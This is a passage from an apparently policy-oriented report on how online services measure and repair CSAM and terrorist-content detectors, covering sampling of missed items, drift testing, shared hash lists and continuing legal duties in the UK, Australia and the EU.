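Industry totals are just as hard to interpret. Companies share information about suspected child sexual exploitation through Lantern, a program run by the Tech Coalition. According to the *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, this sharing led companies to act against 102,082 accounts that year. The *Lantern transparency report 2025* gives about 31,500, a 69% fall, even though companies shared more information. Companies report these outcomes voluntarily, and the Tech Coalition warns that yearly changes reflect how companies track them.

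The *Annual Report* of INHOPE, an international network of hotlines, shows that 4,781,125 records of suspected CSAM were exchanged in 2025, up from 1,055,210 in 2024. INHOPE calls this an increase of more than 450%, but it is about 350%. It is unclear from these totals whether detectors missed more material in 2025 than in 2024.

### Checking what the detector didn't flag

The most direct check is to review a random sample of unflagged uploads. Random sampling doesn't favor any kind of evasion, but it is very expensive. If 1 unflagged item in 100,000 is illegal, a sample of 300,000 would contain about three illegal items and take 2,500 hours to review at 30 seconds per item. Finding three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 485,000 to 1 in 34,000. For a service with 10 million uploads a day, that range means between about 20 and 290 missed illegal items daily.

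Services can make better use of the same reviewing effort by sampling more heavily where illegal content is more likely. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Its system favours items with many views and high risk scores, then corrects the estimate for that bias. In three policy areas, using risk scores raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. To estimate the number of missed items in the same way, a service would count each illegal item found in the sample as 1/π items, where π is the item's probability of being sampled.

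The gain is smaller for evasion. Suppose a service reviews 1 in 10 of the unflagged items that scored just below the threshold and 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Reviewers find 20 illegal items near the threshold and one elsewhere, so the estimate is 200 + 10,000 = 10,200 missed items. If they had not happened to find that last item, the estimate would have been 200. An effective alteration pushes an item's score far below the threshold, where the service samples least. Sampling near the threshold works well for finding near misses, but a service that samples only there will miss the most successful evasion.

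Pinterest also has a language model label the sampled items, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But when violations are rare enough, the labeller's false positives far outnumber them. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller is wrong about 0.1% of the others, roughly half the violations it reports will be false. If 1 in 100,000 items were illegal, a labeller with that error rate would wrongly flag about 300 items in a sample of 300,000 and correctly flag at most three. Those results would be useless for measuring how common illegal content is, but people would have to check only about 300 items instead of 300,000. They would still need to review some of the items the labeller passed, because an alteration that evades the detector may evade the labeller too.

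Other sources of missed items cost less:

- **User and hotline reports** don't depend on the detector. In 2025 the IWF assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 69% contained or led to CSAM. But people rarely report content they were looking for, and Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between user reports and measured violations. Reports are much better for discovering how a detector fails than for counting how often.
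- **Rescanning** compares old uploads with newly listed hashes. If a hotline lists an image in June and the service finds that a user uploaded it in March, the service has found a miss and knows how long it lasted.
- **Planted test items** are harmless images that the service uploads to itself after adding their hashes to a private test list. If the system doesn't flag them, something has broken, such as a list update or the processing of a new file format. Altered versions can also test the matching threshold, but harmless images can't show whether a CSAM classifier works.

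Rescanning can also measure a classifier, because the new hashes identify illegal items that the classifier processed before those items were listed. If 200 past uploads match new hashes and the classifier caught 120 of them at the time, its detection rate on those items was 60%. The service must include uploads it has already removed, because a search of only what is still online would find the 80 misses and none of the successes. Even a complete search covers only material that somebody eventually found and listed.

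### Estimating what two detectors both missed

A service with two detectors can use the overlap in what they find to estimate how many illegal items both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose both detectors run on the same uploads and reviewers confirm every flag. Detector A finds 400 illegal items, and detector B finds 300, including 200 that A also found.

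B found 200 of A's 400 items, which suggests that B catches half of all illegal items. Since B found 300 altogether, the total should be about 600. In general,

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each detector found and m is the number both found. Together the detectors found 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 different items, so about 100 were missed by both.

This assumes that B is equally likely to catch an item whether or not A caught it. Evasion can easily violate that assumption. Suppose offenders also uploaded 300 items altered in a way that defeats both detectors. The three counts would stay the same, so the estimate would still be 600, but the true total would be 900 and the detectors would have missed 400. The usual margin of error for these counts is only about 34 items either way, which makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

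The estimate can also be too high. Hash matching mostly finds known files, and a classifier may be better at finding new ones, so the two may overlap very little. If both found only 50 of the same items, the formula would give a total of 2,400. Separate estimates for known and new material help, provided each detector can find both kinds. Replacing one detector with a source that fails for different reasons, such as user reports, also helps. The service has to let both sources examine an item before removing it. If it deletes every upload A flags before B runs, the overlap is zero and the formula fails.

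Even so, the method takes few resources, and a sudden rise in the estimated number of misses deserves investigation. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that offenders aren't evading detection.

### Testing on newer material

Developers often test a classifier on items randomly held out from the collection they used to train it. The test items come from the same months as the training items and share their slang, events and image styles. In a time-split test, the developer trains on older material and tests on newer material, which is closer to what happens after release.

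Here are invented results for a classifier trained on material from before 2025, with the false positive rate held constant:

| Test material | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Random sample from before 2025 | 93% |
| January to March 2025 | 90% |
| April to June 2025 | 86% |
| July to September 2025 | 79% |
| October to December 2025 | 75% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would expect 93%. If the service needs at least 85%, it should plan to retrain about every six months. The real decline may be steeper, because the newer test items are mostly material that somebody managed to find.

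*No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comment moderation, separates two kinds of drift. Moderators may change what they count as abusive or, more likely according to the study, people may change what they post. Developers may have to relabel old examples that supported a group if a government bans it, but they need new examples if supporters of an already banned group adopt new slang.

Most of the recent measurements concern hate speech. *HALTT* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance when classifiers were tested on material from a different period. In *ParsHate* (2026), a classifier of Persian hate speech scored above 88 out of 100 on posts from 2020 to 2022, close in time to its training data, but between the mid-50s and mid-60s on posts from 2013 to 2015. Because the test posts were older than the training data, the result shows that distance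 in time matters but doesn't predict how much performance will fall over the next year. Models trained on a single year's posts did worse overall, probably because they had too few examples. Developers who retrain should therefore usually add new material to the old instead of replacing it.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. GPT-4o, the best model overall, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on hateful posts, and the researchers report that most models got worse at detecting hate.

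That reading is probably too pessimistic. When hateful posts become rarer, F1 falls even if a model's error rates stay the same. The scores of models that called almost everything harmless imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to about 30%. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that its detection rate was about 80% in both 2017 and 2022, while its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from hateful posts becoming rarer. Anyone tracking drift should report the detection rate and the false positive rate separately for each period.

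Their experiment on new words is closer to the problem of coded language. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined term of the same meaning. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences. They also found that a model's rank on four fixed benchmarks did not predict its rank on the yearly posts.

The same causes apply to detectors of terrorist material and CSAM, though these figures don't give their rate of decline. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (2024) warns against collecting extremist posts only in the days around an attack or a demonstration. A classifier trained on such posts may learn the names and slogans of that week and do poorly on propaganda from quieter periods.

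### The repair cycle

Suppose a hotline tells a service that it is hosting 40 copies of a listed abuse video. Staff first remove the copies, make any reports the law requires, search for more copies and decide how urgent the failure is. When the warning comes from a statistic instead, they should check that the change is real. Before Pinterest staff accept that violations have risen, they relabel the same sample and send the items that most affect the estimate to experts.

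The next job is to find the root cause, and the service's logs usually narrow it down:

| What the logs show | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The detector never ran | Processing fault | Fix the fault and scan the affected uploads |
| The original's hash wasn't on the service's list | Late or failed list update | Update the list and rescan old uploads |
| The hash was listed, but the copy was too far from it | Altered copy | Add the copy's hash and review the threshold |
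| The classifier scored the item just below the threshold | Drift, or a strict threshold | Retrain, or adjust the threshold |
| The classifier gave the item a very low score | Unfamiliar material or deliberate evasion | Add training examples and run a new adaptive test |

A service can add a hash of the missed version within minutes, so this is the best emergency repair. But the hash stops only that version and close copies of it, and a motivated offender may soon upload another. Retraining the classifier takes longer but may catch versions nobody has seen yet. It can also change the classifier's decisions on unrelated content.

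Regression tests check for that kind of damage. The developer keeps a permanent set of past failures, adds each new one, and runs every new version of the detector on the whole set. The set should also include items the detector has always caught and lawful material that resembles illegal material. Suppose a retrained classifier catches 36 of the 40 missed videos. On 2,000 older illegal items, it catches 10 that the previous version missed but misses 60 that the previous version caught. It also wrongly flags 0.4% of news footage, up from 0.2%. The retraining fixed most of the reported failures but made the detector worse overall, so the developer shouldn't release it.

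Repairing failures that people deliberately provoked doesn't always help with ordinary content. *Hatevolution* tested the models from Vidgen and colleagues' four rounds of testing and repair. On the Reddit posts, the first-round model averaged 0.60 and the fourth-round model 0.59, so the extra rounds brought no gain.

For CSAM, an authorised body would have to hold the regression set and run each new classifier on it. A service can generally keep hashes and old scores and use them to recheck some matching decisions.

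A new version that passes testing should go live in stages. The service can first run it alongside the old version while acting only on the old version's decisions. Moderators then review a sample of the uploads on which the two disagree. This reveals false positives on the service's real content before they affect users, and offenders can't observe the new version's decisions. The new version can then take over a small share of uploads, and later all of them.

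The service should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a doubling of successful appeals, and keep the old version ready to run. Rolling back reopens the gap that the repair closed. Keeping new hashes separate from the retrained classifier lets the service withdraw a bad model without losing the emergency repair.

The tools that measure performance also need careful checking. Whenever Pinterest updates the risk model behind its sampling, it calculates the results with both the old and new scores and checks that they agree. Dobi and colleagues also found that recall differed by more than ten percentage points between language models used as labellers, so they insist on checking every model update against expert-labelled examples. Without this check, a new labeller could make a failing detector appear to recover.

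### Sharing hashes and signals

One service's repair can protect others if it shares what it found. Three large sharing schemes work differently:

| | GIFCT database | IWF Hash List | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Terrorist and violent extremist content | Child sexual abuse images and videos | Signals of child sexual exploitation |
| Size | About 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025 | 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025 | 983,602 signals shared in 2025, including 369,230 hashes |
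| Who adds entries | Member companies and GIFCT | IWF assessors | Participating companies |
| Who can use it | Members that sign an agreement | 54 subscribing members in 2025 | 31 enrolled companies |

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) shows that the 2.4 million hashes in its database represent about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six hashes per item. The database grew by about 123,500 hashes in 2025, yet GIFCT's *2024 Annual and Transparency Report* (2025) also gives 408,000 distinct items. Either most of the new hashes were for items already in the database, or removals offset the new items. Growth in the number of hashes is therefore a poor measure of how much more terrorist material members can detect.

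GIFCT can also open a special label for footage made by an attacker. It responded formally to 14 incidents in 2025, but only two involved sharing hashes of such footage. One was a livestreamed stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, on 16 December. The database held 6,652 hashes for that attack at the end of the year. The Christchurch label still covered 90,772 hashes almost seven years after the Christchurch attack.

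GIFCT ended 2025 with 39 members, after seven joined and X left. It lists 23 companies and services that had connected or were connecting to the database. Offenders can still avoid the database by posting on services that don't use it.

Lantern deals more directly with offenders who move between services, because companies can share web addresses, account details and keywords as well as hashes. In 2025, for example, Meta shared a link to the file-hosting service MEGA, whose staff confirmed that it led to CSAM, disabled it and closed four accounts. Such signals go out of date as offenders adapt, and the Tech Coalition plans to prioritize recent events. A more basic limitation is that only five companies connected to Lantern through software in 2025, while 22 used it through a web page. The web page may be adequate for investigating a single account, but it is poorly suited to matching hundreds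 of thousands of hashes.

Incompatible hash formats also limit sharing. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* describes a project with NCMEC, Meta, Google and the child-safety organisation Thorn that lets companies using different video hashes match against NCMEC's list of known videos. The project hashed 435,000 videos in 2025 and more than 784,000 since it began. Of the 57 Tech Coalition members that answered its annual survey, 13 had no video hashing, down from 17 in 2024.

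### Errors in shared lists

A wrong entry in a shared list can cause the same mistake on many services. If 1% of GIFCT's distinct items were lawful, its members would have about 4,000 lawful images and videos on their lists. Neither GIFCT nor Lantern triggers automatic removal. Each company decides what to do about a match, which protects users only if companies review matches properly.

The IWF has the most thorough checks of the three. According to its *All-time hash data*, a person views and grades every image. In 2025 the IWF also reviewed almost 198,000 images and videos to check or add to existing records. Its *Our Methodology and Data Standards* says that a quality team of five reports to a different director from the rest of the hotline, so the people checking the grades don't answer to the manager responsible for them.

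GIFCT relies on members to comment on each other's hashes, and only about 2% of hashes had any feedback at the end of 2025. Most of that feedback agreed with the entry, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so this is weak evidence about the other 98%. Members may also delete a hash because they no longer have the original file, which is sensible because nobody can check whether a hash belongs on the list without seeing the file.

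Lantern's participants deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, including 24,905 hashes. They made some of these deletions because of limits on how long companies may keep data, and the Tech Coalition records only the date and type of each deletion, so the total can't be used as a count of errors. Only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it, so if that company is slow to respond, every other participant has to remember to ignore the bad signal.

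Deleting a wrong hash prevents further false matches but doesn't undo earlier ones. Each service also has to search its records for uploads it removed because of that hash, restore the lawful ones and lift any penalties on the users who posted them.

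## Legal duties to keep improving

Offenders can change their methods after a detector passes its test, so a law that requires only one test protects people less over time. The UK, Australia and the EU have all written duties that continue after the first test. These duties differ in which companies they bind, what those companies must do and how a regulator could show that a company had failed to comply.

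### Five ways to write a continuing duty

A law can require a company to follow a process, achieve a particular result, invest in better technology, repeat its tests at set intervals, or report to a regulator. A regulator can enforce any of these duties, but a company can meet each one without getting better at detecting altered material.

| Duty | What a regulator can enforce | How a company can meet it on paper only |
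|---|---|---|
| Follow a process | A missing plan or a skipped step | Hold reviews that never change anything |
| Reach a result | A detection rate below the required figure | Choose an easy test set |
| Invest | Spending or projects that fall short | Count work it would have done anyway |
| Re-test at intervals | A late or missing test | Repeat the same fixed test every year |
| Report | A late, incomplete or false report | Publish counts that don't reveal misses |

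A company could meet a duty to reach a set result, which looks like the strictest kind of duty, by testing its detector on outdated material. In its 2024 consultation, Ofcom considered fixed minimum figures, such as 95% precision and 75% recall, and rejected them partly because a detector can score very differently on two datasets. Evasion strengthens that objection. Suppose a law required a 90% detection rate on altered copies, and a company tested its detector every January on alterations collected in 2026. It could report 92% every year until 2030 while offenders moved to alterations that the test set doesn't include. To prevent this, the law would have to require new altered items for each test and have someone other than the company choose them.

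Ofcom's preferred alternative was a pass mark periodically recalculated from the results of testing similar detectors on the same data. A detector that did not improve while its competitors did would eventually have failed. But if a new kind of alteration had defeated all the detectors, the pass mark would have fallen too. Ofcom dropped the idea when it dropped independent testing.

Process duties are much easier to enforce, because an inspector can check a plan without handling illegal images. Reporting duties are also easy to enforce, but they can discourage companies from looking for failures. A service that searches hard for missed items will report more of them than one that doesn't, so a regulator that treats a high count as a bad sign will punish the more careful service.

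### What UK accreditation asks about the future

The UK's accreditation standards rely mostly on process. Their fourth Principle, Maintainability, concerns whether the developer can modify, repair or update a detector so that it stays accurate, including when new threats appear. Ofcom's May 2026 draft gives this Principle four Objectives, which cover managing risks and updates, quality assurance and monitoring, looking after data, and using customers' feedback.

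Maintainability makes up only 10% of the Overall Score, though this weight doesn't affect who passes. Ofcom gave Maintainability less weight than the other Principles because it expected to review each detector's accreditation periodically. That reason is good only if the reviews are frequent enough to catch a decline.

Three of Ofcom's sample questions on quality assurance matter most for evasion. The first is what would lead the developer to update or retrain the detector. Ofcom's example reasons include shifts in the data, new regulations and advances in content moderation, and its example triggers include performance tests and legal advice. The second question is about real-time monitoring, and the third is about emergency updates. Full marks on the third require rigorous procedures and rapid deployment, but Ofcom doesn't define "rapid" in hours or days.

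A developer could score zero on all three questions and still pass that Objective. The sample list has eight questions on quality assurance, worth 40 points. Full marks on the other five would earn 25 points, which converts to 62.5 out of 100, above the pass mark of 40 out of 100. Those five cover how the developer builds quality checks into its work, measures them, applies them across teams, governs development and records its decisions. A company that does all this well would probably have some plan for emergencies too. But limited evidence on the three questions earns only one point each, and the developer can pass without those points, so it has little reason to improve that plan. In the 2024 proposals, emergency updates had their own Objective.

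Objective 3.2, under the Robustness Principle, more directly requires the detector to maintain its expected performance over time, and requires someone to monitor and report any decline. The draft doesn't specify who should receive the report or how soon. The 2024 wording referred to performance "when deployed", while the 2026 draft also accepts representative tests.

A detector could meet Ofcom's Objective 3.2, "Consistent Performance Over Time", without an acceptable record of its past performance. Ofcom's three sample questions on this Objective concern heavy demand, routine evaluation with historical results, and testing before updates. A developer that got five points for handling heavy demand, one for testing updates and none for routine evaluation would score 40 and pass.

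Other questions partly make up for this. Under Performance Metrics, Ofcom asks for long-term studies of the detector. A study shorter than six months earns one point, and Ofcom would prefer one longer than a year. Under Maintainability, it asks about regression tests and about contingency plans for large-scale manipulation or serious moderation failures. Developers who have prepared all this should repair failures faster. But an assessor who reads the plans at the time of the application can't tell whether the developer will still be following them two years later.

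Some respondents to the consultation raised similar concerns. One said it was unclear how anyone would measure consistent performance over time. Another pointed out that drift is normal for machine-learning systems, which need regular updating. Ofcom referred them to the sample questions, including the one on retraining. It also cited Maintainability in reply to X's request for continuous evaluation. Maintainability relies on evidence that the developer has procedures, which is a weaker safeguard than the repeated measurement X requested.

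### Which updates need a new accreditation

In its feasibility study for Ofcom, PUBLIC mentions a proposed four-year accreditation cycle and advises Ofcom to consider whether four years is suitable, given how quickly developers change their tools and how performance can decline. By the end of a four-year term, an image classifier might face pictures from several generations of image generators that didn't exist when it was accredited.

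In its final advice in May 2026, Ofcom still envisaged re-accreditation at set intervals, but the draft standards it recommended contain no interval or expiry date, so the four-year figure isn't part of them. Ofcom also didn't decide which updates would require a new accreditation. When Cyacomb asked what a developer could change without losing accreditation, Ofcom replied that it would consider the question when putting the scheme into operation. The National Crime Agency was worried about routine updates as well as emergencies, because a service may upgrade its own systems faster than the developer can adapt the detector.

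One approach in PUBLIC's study ties accreditation to a particular version of a detector. A significantly updated version would need re-accreditation before Ofcom could require it in a Technology Notice, while the original would stay accredited until its term ended. This protects users from untested changes. But if offenders learned to evade the original, Ofcom could still order services to use it, and could not require the repaired version until it was re-accredited.

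Much depends on what counts as "significant", which PUBLIC did not define. Adding a hash to a list changes what the detector flags, but it would be unreasonable to require a new application for each one when the IWF added more than 300,000 images and videos in 2025. It is harder to say whether retraining a classifier is significant, because the product may look the same to customers but behave differently on millions of uploads.

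Ofcom could avoid much of this difficulty by approving some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. A plan for a detector might allow new hashes at any time, and retraining if detection does not get worse for any tested category of evasion and the false positive rate stays below an agreed ceiling. A completely new model would still need a full assessment.

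At present, the main check on updates covers changes already made. In its sample application form, Ofcom asks developers seeking re-accreditation for a version history and a summary of significant changes. Ofcom also asks who will maintain the detector. An open-source detector is eligible only if it has an identifiable owner or someone else responsible for its upkeep.

### The duty to use "best endeavours"

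Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can also make a service use its best endeavours to develop or source a CSEA detector that meets the Minimum Standards.

Best endeavours is a duty to try, so a provider that works seriously on the problem and fails hasn't necessarily broken it. It would be odd to penalise a company for not inventing something that nobody knows how to build. To make the duty enforceable, Ofcom has to list the steps the provider must take and set a reasonable period for each, considering the provider's size and capacity and the state of the technology. "Commission an adaptive test from an authorised body by 1 June and submit a repair plan by 1 September" would be a much better step than "Improve detection of altered images", because Ofcom could prove that the provider had missed either deadline.

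The 36-month limit on Notices to use accredited detectors doesn't apply here, so Ofcom could spread the steps over a longer period. It must review compliance before the last deadline and can then issue a further Notice. But the provider's duty is to reach the Minimum Standards, which set no minimum detection rate. Once its technology meets them, the provider has no obvious duty under this power to keep improving it.

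The Act also requires Ofcom to weigh less before issuing this kind of Notice. Ofcom doesn't have to particularly consider free expression, privacy law, effects on journalism or whether a less intrusive measure would work. This makes some sense, because a company can develop a tool without scanning anyone's messages. But critics could fairly answer that a company ordered to spend years building a scanner will later find it hard to argue against using it.

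According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's annual report for 2025 confirmed that it had issued no Technology Notices, because the government hadn't yet published the standards. Ofcom must report every year on its use of these powers and on the technology that meets the standards or is on its way to meeting them. The report could become a useful public record of progress, although the Act doesn't require it to include detection rates.

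### Ofcom's codes of practice

Ofcom's codes apply to far more services than Technology Notices are likely to. The first codes on illegal content, in force since 17 March 2025, recommend that certain services use hash matching to find known CSAM in public posts. Services don't have to follow the codes, but the law treats those that do as complying with the relevant safety duties. Those that take other measures instead must record them and explain how they meet the duties.

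This gives companies certainty, which makes them more likely to install detectors. It also lets a service follow the recommendation on hash matching while offenders evade its detector. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed a measure that would put more pressure on services to improve. Providers would assess whether technology exists that is accurate, effective and free enough from bias to find certain harms, including CSAM, and deploy it if so. A service could nominally comply by concluding each time that no suitable technology exists. Ofcom would then have to show that the assessment was wrong, which would be much easier if an independent body had measured detection rates.

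Ofcom's November 2026 amendments to the codes, which cover technology for finding new CSAM, were still before Parliament in early December. A separate change on intimate images was further along. In May, MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026) reported that Ofcom expected that change to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament agreed.

The Act also requires providers to review their compliance regularly, and as soon as reasonably practicable after any significant change to the design or operation of their service. A new method of evasion doesn't change the service's design, so it wouldn't trigger an immediate review, and the provider might not examine the problem until its next regular one.

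### A detector that loses ground in year 1

Suppose Ofcom accredits an image detector in month 0 and orders a social media service to use it by month 9. The requirement then lasts 36 months, the longest the Act allows. In month 12, offenders adopt a new kind of alteration, which soon accounts for 40% of altered copies. The detector catches only 20% of those copies but still catches 90% of the rest, so its detection rate on altered copies falls from 90% to 62%.

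| | Who must notice? | Who must act? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No duty under the Act, though it described its monitoring to the assessor | No duty under the Act, though its contract with the service may create one | No date |
| Service | Must review its compliance with its safety duties regularly | Must keep using the detector and keep its safety systems proportionate | No fixed date |
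| Ofcom | Must review how far the service has used the detector, and how effectively | May vary or revoke the Notice, or issue another after its review | Month 45 for the review |

Ofcom's review is the only step with a firm deadline, and it could come 33 months after the evasion began. Ofcom can act much sooner. The Notice must state when Ofcom intends to review it, so Ofcom could commit to yearly reviews, and it can also demand information from the service at other times. The *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom order a service to use an accredited detector more effectively. Such an order would help if the service had set the wrong threshold, but it can't fix a classifier that gives the altered images very low scores.

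The Act places no duty on the developer, even though the developer is best placed to make the repair. Ofcom could fill this gap when it sets up the scheme by requiring developers to give prompt notice of serious failures if they want to keep their accreditation. The draft standards do require the developer to have a way of using customers' feedback, so a service that noticed the problem could report it to the developer.

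Suppose the service tells the developer about the evasion in month 15, and the developer finishes a retrained version in month 18. If Ofcom treats the new version as a significant update, it needs re-accreditation. PUBLIC estimated that a first accreditation would take 4 to 9 months, but didn't study re-accreditation. If re-accreditation took as long, Ofcom could add the new version to the Notice between months 22 and 27, which is 10 to 15 months after the evasion began. A shorter procedure for repairs would reduce this delay.

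The service can add hashes of the missed copies straight away, assuming Ofcom treats the list as separate from the accredited version. It could also run the retrained version alongside the accredited one, if data protection and privacy law allow it. The Notice sets a minimum, and a service that takes its general safety duties seriously would do more. But a service that wanted to do only the minimum could keep running the accredited version and would probably have a good defence until Ofcom changed the Notice.

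### Australia's development programmes

Australia has gone further than the UK in making large services pay for better detection. Two industry standards, in force since 22 December 2024, cover CSAM and pro-terror material. One applies to "relevant electronic services", such as messaging, email and online games with chat, and the other to "designated internet services", a broad group that includes file storage and some generative AI services. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, wrote and enforces both standards.

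The standards require certain large services to run a development programme. A messaging service meets the size threshold if it averaged at least one million monthly active users in Australia over the previous calendar year. The provider must invest in systems, processes and technologies that improve its own ability, or that of other providers, to detect this material and to deter and disrupt people who share it. The programme must also include cooperation with other organisations.

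The duty matters most for encrypted services. The standards don't require a provider to build a systemic weakness into its encryption, and they excuse it from some detection duties that are technically infeasible. The development duty still applies, so the provider must keep looking for a solution. In this respect the Australian rule is stronger than the UK's best endeavours duty, which binds no provider until Ofcom completes the long process of issuing a Notice.

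The standards don't specify how much a company must spend, either in dollars or as a share of revenue. A fixed share would be easy to check but could waste a lot of money, since a company might fund poor research just to reach the figure. Without one, eSafety has to argue about whether a programme is adequate. A large company already employs engineers who work on abuse detection, and it could relabel their work as its programme. Its membership of an industry body might count as the cooperation.

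eSafety can require a provider to report what it did and spent in a calendar year and how this improved safety. The question about results is the most valuable part. If a provider reports that it spent A$5 million and raised its detection rate on newly altered copies from 60% to 75%, eSafety can judge the programme. The figure for spending alone would tell it very little. Nothing in the duty makes providers measure resistance to evasion, though, so eSafety would have to ask for that.

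A company that breaks a standard can face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. In 2025, eSafety publicised enforcement that included formal warnings to the operators of a random video-chat app and of "nudify" websites. Those cases concerned basic protections for children. As of the end of 2025, eSafety hadn't announced a penalty over a development programme, so it is unclear how little a company can do before eSafety acts.

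Australia has more experience with compulsory reporting. In July 2024, under separate powers, eSafety ordered Apple, Discord, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp to report every six months for two years on how they were tackling child sexual abuse. In its first summary, in August 2025, eSafety criticised Apple and YouTube for failing to say how many user reports of such abuse they had received. Repeating the questions lets a regulator see whether a company has fixed a gap since the last round.

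### Scanning for CSAM in the EU

EU privacy law restricts providers' access to private messages. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception allowing messaging and email services to scan for CSAM voluntarily, and in 2024 it extended the exception to 3 April 2026. Scanning after that date depends on later legislation or another legal basis.

The conditions in the 2021 rules in effect required providers to keep their technology current. A provider had to use technology in line with the industry's state of the art, choose the least intrusive kind and limit errors as far as possible. A detector that met these conditions in 2021 could later fail them, without any change to its code, as the state of the art advanced. The conditions applied only while a provider chose to scan, so one that found them too demanding could stop scanning.

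Providers also had to publish yearly reports, which included the number and rate of false positives for each technology. They didn't have to estimate how much abuse material they had missed. The focus on false positives suits a law about exceptions to privacy, but it meant that a detector could become much easier to evade without its published error rate changing. In a 2023 report, the European Commission found that providers' data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate.

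The permanent replacement has been under negotiation since May 2022. The Commission's original proposal would have let authorities order a service to detect CSAM, using technology that was effective, reliable and in line with the state of the art. A new EU centre would have supplied detection technology free of charge, though services could have used their own. In November 2025, governments in the Council of the EU agreed a different position, which dropped compulsory detection and made the voluntary scheme permanent. The Council's text would also let authorities make high-risk services contribute to developing technology that reduces their risks. This requirement resembles Australia's development duty and would have the same weakness if authorities didn't ask for measured results. The proposal was still in dispute on 1 December 2026, when researchers opposed the scanning of private messages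 in the open letter.

### Terrorist content and the largest platforms

The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022, imposes a stronger duty on fewer services. A national authority can decide that a hosting service is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because the service has received at least two final removal orders in the past 12 months. The service must then take specific measures to protect itself against such content. It must report on these measures within three months, and every year after that until the authority decides the service is no longer exposed.

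These measures must effectively reduce the service's exposure, so this is partly a duty to achieve a result. If they aren't enough, the authority can order the service to do what is necessary to comply. But the service chooses its own measures, and the regulation doesn't oblige it to use automated tools. The trigger also depends on what authorities find. A service whose detector misses thousands of altered propaganda videos could avoid the duty if it receives no removal orders.

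The Digital Services Act imposes broader duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks from illegal content every year, and again before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Each assessment must consider how their content moderation systems affect the risks, and whether people are deliberately manipulating the service. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

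Each platform also pays for an independent audit at least once a year. If the auditor recommends changes, the platform has one month to adopt a report that explains how it will make them or justifies not doing so. The audit is the closest any of these laws comes to a regular outside check on whether a company keeps its defences current. An auditor could ask for worst-category detection rates and evidence of adaptive testing, but the Act doesn't require either. The audit also covers all of a platform's duties, so the auditor may spend very little time on its terrorism and CSAM detectors.

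Most online platforms, apart from small ones, must also publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. A platform can comply by publishing one average for all kinds of content, but a rate that combines spam, counterfeit goods and terrorist videos is almost useless to a buyer or regulator interested in evasion.

### Why the AI Act's robustness rule mostly doesn't apply

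Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model fail. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

However, the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary content moderation by online platforms, so Article 15 generally doesn't cover a classifier that a social network uses to find CSAM or terrorist propaganda. A tool that police use to assess the reliability of evidence could be on the list. A detector that estimates people's ages from their faces needs a closer legal check, because the list also includes some systems that sort people by biometric features. A platform that wants Article 15's protections for an ordinary detector has to write them into its contract with the supplier.
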